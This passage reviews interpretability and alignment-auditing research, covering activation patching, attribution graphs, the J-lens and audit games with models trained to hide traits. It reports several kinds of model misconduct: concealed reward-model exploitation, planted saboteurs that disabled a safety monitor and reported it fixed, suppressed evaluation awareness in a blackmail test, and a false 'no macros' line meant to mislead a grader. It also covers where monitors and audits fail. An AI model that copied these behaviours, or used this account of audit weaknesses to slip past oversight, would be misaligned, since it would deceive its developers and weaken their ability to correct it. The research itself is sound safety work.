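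They also tested facts that a model may pick up from a text but can't easily report: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a book, and the native language of a student writing in English. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the documents themselves, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. This partly answers the complaint that reading the text worked just as well on older benchmarks, because the descriptions brought out information that Qwen couldn't report from the documents. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, did much better than Qwen did with either.

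Explaining why a model gave an answer is harder. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the mark. If its answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's description whether this had happened. The judge's results didn't improve after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and changes that helped on most other tests didn't improve them either. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools that read activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how edits to a prompt would change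 a model's behaviour.

Denamganaï's version of the test suggests a different explanation, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A linear probe on the activations could detect whether a hint had caused the model's answer. The autoencoders' descriptions of the same activations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read the descriptions recovered little of this information.

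## Intervention experiments and what they establish

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a marked answer had influenced Qwen3-8B by removing the mark from the prompt. In an intervention experiment, a researcher instead changes an activation partway through a run. If the output changes, the later layers must have used something she changed. This result takes her from the first level of Pearl's ladder to the second.

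In an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in languages such as Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens's lists about equally often in all four. The researchers then replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French. The model now identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Decoding alone would have suggested that the model was using this representation in all four tasks.

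### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The researcher records the activations from the clean run. She then runs the corrupted prompt, but replaces one activation with its clean counterpart. To measure the result she needs a single number, such as the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". The normalised effect is

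(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the number is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after the patch:

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3 / 4 = 0.75

The patch restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

The measured effect of an activation depends on the direction of the test, so an effect of 0.75 doesn't mean that the activation is responsible for three quarters of the answer. Suppose two components both carry the information about Texas, and either is enough to produce the answer. Patching either one into the corrupted run restores the answer, so each has an effect of 1. If the researcher instead copies corrupted activations into the clean run, one at a time, each has an effect of 0, because the other component still supplies the information.

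Patching results also depend on the choice of prompts. Both prompts ask for a capital, so any component that represents this request has much the same activation in both runs. Patching it will have little effect, even if the model can't answer without it.

In steering, the researcher also has to choose how large a vector to add, and a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output. Steering experiments therefore need a control that adds a random vector of the same size.

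### Attribution graphs

Patching tests a component that someone has already picked out, and a large model has too many components to test them all. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding candidates to test. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

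The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Both use only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs, because a concept that the model strengthens over several layers can appear as a single feature. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

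Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The team tested this with a small 18-layer model, on prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of these prompts.

To study one prompt, the researchers make the two models' outputs match exactly. They add the transcoder's errors back in as separate items that nobody can interpret, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. Because these steps guarantee the match, it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation agrees with the curve but may diverge from it further away.

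Fixing the attention patterns also makes the influences easy to calculate. The contribution of one feature to another is its activation times the weight of the connection, and a feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a Texas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, from a "say a capital" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6, and −0.2 from the error terms:

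4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 3

Texas supplies 2 of the 3 units. A full graph can have millions of such connections, so a program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers label these by hand and group similar ones, because no automatic grouping worked well enough. A published diagram with half a dozen boxes therefore depends on many human decisions.

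The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas and another from the word "capital" to "say a capital", which met at "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals. They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit the results. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model both reasoned through Texas and used a memorised link.

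In another case, Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green". This changed the likely final word only when done at the line break, which is good evidence that the model chose the rhyme in advance. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

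An addition problem shows how easy it is to read too much into an intervention. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was about right and the last digit was wrong, as expected from the graph. This doesn't establish that the model used the 9 twice, even though 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against taking such number patterns too seriously.

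Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, which is a subjective judgment. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even there they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the cases existence proofs because the cases show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

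The companion paper reports more systematic checks. When the team switched features off in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graph, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The team also made identical changes to the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded from layer to layer, so a single link in a graph is better supported than a long chain.

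The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, so any effect on features before that layer has to match the graph. Because some agreement is automatic, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Like Arora and colleagues' circuits, these graphs don't show why the model drew on one word rather than another. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns through the features involved.

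### Swapping concepts with the J-lens

The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, doesn't need a trained dictionary. Anthropic observed that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so it looked for representations in Claude that Claude could talk about if asked.

The J in the name stands for Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each slope says how much a number in the final layer changes for a tiny change in a number in an earlier layer. Suppose that raising one number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.03 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another. The slopes are 3 and 1, and the lens uses their average, 2. Averaging over many prompts and positions removes what is peculiar to any one context. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by the table of averages J, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply the unembedding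 matrix W:

word scores = W × rescaled(J × h)

A slope describes the effect of a small change, so the lens can miss effects that only a larger change would produce. For example, a unit in a later layer might stay off until the strength of a concept passes 1. At a strength of 0.5 its slope is zero, although raising the strength to 3 would switch it on. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat the table as the best local straight-line approximation to the later layers and analyse the bias this introduces. They conclude that the lens mainly captures a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon.

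The lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction, which lets researchers swap one concept for another in an activation. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 4). Swapping the 5 units of spider with the 1 unit of ant produces (1, 5, 4), with the last number unchanged. Real directions overlap, so researchers have to solve for the two amounts together.

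On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps put the appropriate new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

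The spider direction might have worked only because it contained a little of the answer, "8". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model represented the concept before the answer.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, considers a related alternative. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of Frenchness with a sense that the answer is a capital city, without identifying France as a separate step. The reviewer thinks the difference in depth counts against this. But when the reviewer's team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts,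 so the alternative remains possible for those prompts.

Arithmetic gave a clearer sequence. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. Patching experiments identified the same layers.

If many parts of the model use the same direction for a concept, one swap should work for many questions. The team replaced France with China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and ran similar tests with months, animals and number words. The correct answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common for concepts that were only weakly present before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which may mean that the model does simple arithmetic in another format or that the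 lens has poor directions for numbers.

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens can describe. It consists of every pattern made by adding together a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25, and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they computed concept directions without using the lens. For each concept, such as China, they took the average activation on prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and tried swapping concepts with each part on 90 prompts.

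| What the researchers swapped | Trials that gave the new answer |
|---|---|
| The J-lens's own direction | 60% |
| The part of the averaged direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically held only 10 to 15% of the variation in these directions, but it produced most of the effect on the model's answer. The rest affected the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. This is also a reason for caution about reconstruction scores, because a tool that captured the other 85 to 90% perfectly would score well but miss most of what determines the answer.

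The team also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position. Under the heaviest version of this intervention, Sonnet 4.5 could hardly answer questions that required an intermediate step, and it wrote much worse translations and sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5. It still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

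The researchers conclude that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this set to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. Whether such comparisons are appropriate is a separate dispute. The researchers claim that the two are similar in function, not in architecture, and say that the lens captures the workspace only approximately.

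The team also tested the theory by training Haiku 4.5 to write down ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested the model without interruptions. In one test, it had to summarise the work of an agent that had planted a bug and pretended to find it. Training reduced the dishonesty of its summaries from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. In a second test, which involved instructions to deceive users, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removal raised it only to 0.23. Removal also made the original model more dishonest in this test, so the result is less specific to the training.

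The reviewer raises a problem with experiments like these, in which the model writes a long answer after the intervention. Removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and this change in wording then influences the rest of the answer. A change in behaviour might come from the wording rather than from earlier reasoning. The swaps on short factual questions mostly avoid this problem. Overall, the reviewer finds the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

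### When several circuits pass the same test

A successful intervention shows that one explanation works, but others may work as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raised this problem for explanations in general, and a very small network is enough to demonstrate it for circuits. Suppose the network has to say whether exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on. It has four units, each with the value 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. They detect "at least one on", "both on", "only A on" and "only B on". The network computes

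score = ½ × (at least one − both) + ½ × (only A + only B)

and answers yes if the score is above ¼. With one switch on, the score is ½ + ½ = 1, and otherwise it is 0.

A researcher who keeps only the units for "at least one" and "both" gets a score of ½ when one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so the network still gives the right answer for every input. She may conclude that the network detects whether any switch is on and then rules out the case where both are. A colleague who keeps only the other two units also gets the right answer for every input, and may conclude that the network checks each switch separately. The two circuits share no units and describe different procedures.

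Either researcher could also remove her circuit and keep the rest. The answers would stay the same and the score would halve, and she would learn that something else was doing the same job. In a real model, though, nobody can try every combination. Even 20 units have more than a million possible subsets, and the grammar circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama had about 200 neurons.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A new kind of intervention can separate explanations that had seemed equivalent, but until someone tries it, the evidence supports the whole class rather than any one explanation in it. They also warn, citing Méloux and colleagues (2025) among others, that without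 a precisely defined target, structure that is no better than a random baseline may score well even on a well-designed measure.

Non-uniqueness damages some claims more than others. In the example, both researchers have found something the network really computes, and each would be wrong only to call it the only circuit. Ameisen and colleagues often found several mechanisms contributing to one answer in parallel, and they argue that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary. That seems right, though it means a graph showing one clear route isn't evidence that the model has no others.

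### How far a replacement model can differ

Attribution graphs have the additional problem that they describe a circuit in the replacement model, not the original. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their own work, using a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart. Features for Copenhagen activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these steps, so its graph doesn't show the exchange. If the original model works this way, the graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

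Checks like the ones in *Circuit Tracing* measure how well a replacement does on a sample of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use formal verification to limit the gap between a component and its replacement for every input in a defined set. The gap is the largest difference in any single output number. If the original component produces (2.0, 0.5) and the replacement produces (1.7, 0.6), the differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.3. Finding the exact worst case is usually impractical, so they search for inputs that produce large gaps, which gives a lower bound on the worst case, and use a verifier to prove an upper bound.

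For GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer and generally grew in later ones. The worst cases found grew along with the proven limit, so the increase isn't just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining a layer 6 autoencoder with the verified limit included in training lowered that limit by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, about 14 at a time.

A stable reading was still hard to guarantee. Under small changes to the input, the method could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, since the mildest changes altered its next-word prediction 21% of the time. If the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement's active features should change too.

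The guarantees apply to one layer at a time, and the sets of inputs they cover are still too small to combine the guarantees into a proof about a whole model. Ladner and Althoff studied replacements for single layers, not the cross-layer replacements used in Anthropic's graphs. The worst case matters more to someone running a safety monitor than to someone who wants to know how a model usually adds numbers.

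### Decoding an error without correcting it

One reason to look inside a model is to correct its mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, using 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which physicians had judged to involve a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The information seemed to be in the activations, so the researchers tried to make the model act on it.

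The most successful method added the difference between the model's average activation on hazards it caught and on hazards it missed. At high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct answers. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and spoiled 5, while a random direction corrected 7 and spoiled 7. Computing time ran out before a random control could be run at the highest strength, but at half that strength the chosen direction was clearly better than a random one.

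Other methods did worse. Steerling-8B is a model whose computation passes through a layer of labelled medical concepts, which users can turn up or down. Adjusting the hazard concepts, at the best of the main settings, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so the labels didn't help. Changing autoencoder features in Qwen had no effect on any case.

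Basu and colleagues attribute that last result to later layers compensating for the change, but the autoencoder is a more likely cause. They trained it on only 62,662 activations, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is far from sparse. An imperfect reconstruction normally disturbs a model somewhat, no matter which features one changes. Here nothing changed, even with random features, so the intervention may not have reached the rest of the model at all.

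The headline result, a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs, is also too large. It comes from subtracting the 45% of hazards that the model flagged from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, not the share of hazards it catches. A fair comparison would set the probe's threshold to give as many false alarms as the model does, then count the hazards the probe catches. The program that searched the model's answers for urgent advice also missed many phrasings. A better version raised the model's score from 45% to 73%, or about 105 of the 144 hazards. So about half of the 79 supposed misses may not have been misses, and steering had fewer real errors to correct.

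The data may have flattered the probe as well. Half the cases were descriptions written by a physician, and the other half were real messages from patients. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would therefore reach an AUROC of

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

That is well short of 0.98, so the probe probably did detect hazards, but the score overstates how well.

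Even with these corrections, the study is a useful warning that finding information in a model doesn't provide a way to make the model use it. *AxBench* similarly found that good detectors of simpler concepts were often poor at steering. The probe can still be useful without correcting the model, and Basu and colleagues suggest running it as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. They also think that further training might succeed where changing activations during a run did not.

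### What a partial account can support

Researchers who build these tools generally accept that their accounts are incomplete. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of models to biology, since both deal with complex systems whose mechanisms nobody designed. They make the comparison in their introduction to work by five organisations that repeated and extended the attribution-graph experiments. Biologists can know what an enzyme does without knowing everything else in the cell, and later discoveries add to that knowledge more often than they overturn it.

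A partial account of a model can still be true. The Dallas experiment would still show that Haiku can reason through an intermediate step even if the model had ten other routes to the answer. A single clear case in the "rabbit" experiment is enough to refute the idea that language models never plan beyond the next word. Researchers can also use such findings to guide further work, for example to decide where in a poem to look for a plan.

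The reply is weaker when someone wants to explain a particular answer. If the graphs are informative for a quarter of prompts, an investigator with 20 suspicious answers can expect to learn something about five of them. She can't choose which five, and the answers that matter most may be the kind the method handles badly.

Intervention experiments don't help with claims that something is absent. The J-lens researchers say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model. In their experiments, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens's lists. The numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the count. If training reinforced a harmful habit often enough, it might become as automatic as this line-breaking, and the lens would then show nothing unusual while the model acted on it.

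## Audits with planted secrets and of models before release

When auditors find nothing wrong with a model, it may be fine or they may have missed something. To measure how often they miss things, researchers run auditing games. One team trains a model to have a trait and not disclose it. Another team, which doesn't know the trait, tries to identify it with a fixed set of tools. Because the first team knows the trait, the researchers can count how often each tool leads to the right answer.

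### The hidden motive game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games in 2025. It relies on the fact that chatbots can learn to exploit mistakes made by the reward model, a second network that scores their answers during part of their training. The researchers wrote fictional documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 such mistakes, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so.

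To win, auditors had to discover that the odd behaviour was meant to earn high scores from the reward model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams succeeded. They contrast this with another 2025 game, in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

People can play a game like this only once, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). This agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

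If ten runs were independent and each had a 13% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

But the auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the ten, and agents that tend to fix on the same early idea aren't independent.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the study's sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the fictional documents. Agents with an autoencoder trained on other text failed. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

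### Finding the motive without the training data

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a natural language autoencoder. They trained it only on generic text, but its verbalizer was a copy of the target and so already had the target's knowledge. Agents with this tool and no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15% of runs. Agents without the tool found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

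The result depended on which layer the researchers chose. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders for a later layer often produced descriptions of particular biases but not of reward models. An auditor who didn't know the secret wouldn't have had that reason to choose the earlier layer.

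The researchers also changed the grading because they thought the earlier study's grader gave too little credit to reports based on the model's internals. They added a clause to credit that evidence, checked the new grader against their own judgement of 22 reports, and then froze it. The procedure is reasonable, but the change favours tools that read internals.

Searching the training data was sometimes easier. Agents that could search only the pretraining text soon looked for "reward model" and found the fictional study, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. The autoencoder helped these agents connect the odd behaviours to the motive, but it didn't help agents find significantly more of the behaviours.

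### Fifty-six models with secrets

A game with one secret can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

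The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses and won if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
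| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools don't use activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer. A helper model supplied many varied prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than chat alone.

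Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Some tools helped the agent with particular models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. No tool that used activations helped to find the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling exposed that behaviour in nearly every run on two versions of the model, because the users the model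 invented often claimed to work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Steering towards honesty created false leads, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

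The scores therefore measure a tool together with the agent using it. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a person or a stronger agent might make better use of the same features. But the scoring was generous, because a real auditor with ten guesses would have to find out which one was right.

### A rehearsal for a real audit

Behavioural methods also did well in a game that closely followed Anthropic's usual checks before a release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. When one of the three had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported the problem as fixed.

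An automated agent tested the five models in about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, was not told which models were saboteurs and had two hours to identify them. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of them. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring ones.

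The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The game is good evidence that an audit would catch a model that openly sabotages its developer's work, but it doesn't cover a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

### How planted traits differ from natural ones

Planted traits may be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of its activations. A trait that develops gradually over ordinary training may leave no such concentrated trace. Detection also depends heavily on how the trait is planted. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although every kind had the same 14 behaviours. Auditors in most of these games also know there is something to find.

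In other ways, planted traits may be harder to find than natural ones. The *AuditBench* models were trained to resist the kinds of question that had made earlier versions confess, whereas a natural flaw may be easy to see. Llama also has quirks of its own, which can distract an agent from the planted one. The most worrying natural case would be a model that conceals a diffuse problem, and these games provide little evidence of how hard that would be to detect.

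### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In an audit of a real model, nobody knows the answer in advance, but auditors can sometimes confirm an explanation afterwards. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder on five such conversations and found that its descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began its answer. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

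In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" active on the original problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean the model had registered the discrepancy, not planned to deceive.

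### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it detects the test. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". They can easily count the cases in which a model mentions being tested, but it may also detect a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him and did not mention suspecting a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

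To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation. A language model judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation, and one positive description was enough to count the conversation. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. In the destructive-coding tests, the model's output never expressed this awareness. The figure was below 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

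Counting a conversation on the strength of one description makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, the share of conversations counted by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The figure for ordinary conversations is much lower, so false hits must have been rarer than that, at least on ordinary text.

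Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with ordinary use, and they also steered the model with a direction derived from prompts stating that it was being tested. Adding the direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

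These checks are good evidence that the measure detects something related to being tested. They don't show how strongly the model suspects a test, and the researchers say the percentages are useful only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model voiced its suspicion, because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long response.

The definition of awareness was also broad enough to include the description "Consistent with swebench task format". A model that has read many benchmark problems could recognise the format without suspecting that it is being tested. Rewriting a problem as an everyday request removes the format along with other signs of a test, so the realism check can't separate recognising the format from suspecting a test. The 26% figure is therefore better evidence that Opus 4.6 recognises the benchmark than that it behaves differently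 as a result.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example of changed behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This steering also changes the model, so 8% isn't an estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use, but the result was a reason not to accept the original score of zero.

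### Claims in system cards

Anthropic includes such findings in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. The company also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, some of it unvoiced.

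In an earlier case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro during training after being told not to, and included a line in its code saying it had used no macros. The transcript was enough to show that the line was false, but interpretability added a motive. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a presumed grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about such explanations. An automated system found unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a model made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or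 a sparse autoencoder.

Bazzani and Mossing cite the result that these tools did no better than the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three model families. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but the transcript usually did too. The output almost never stated that the suspected cause led to the behaviour. The autoencoder's description helped the agent in the coding case, but in other cases the output misled it.

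Most of these behaviours were simple, and every one had a cause that the researchers could test by changing the prompt. System cards often deal with subtler behaviour and with what the model represented at the time, which may suit the tools better. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about what a model represented often imply a cause as well. If Anthropic reports that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, readers will infer that it wouldn't have bypassed the permission otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and separating what a reader could learn from the transcript from what only the tool revealed. Most case studies in system cards don't separate the two.

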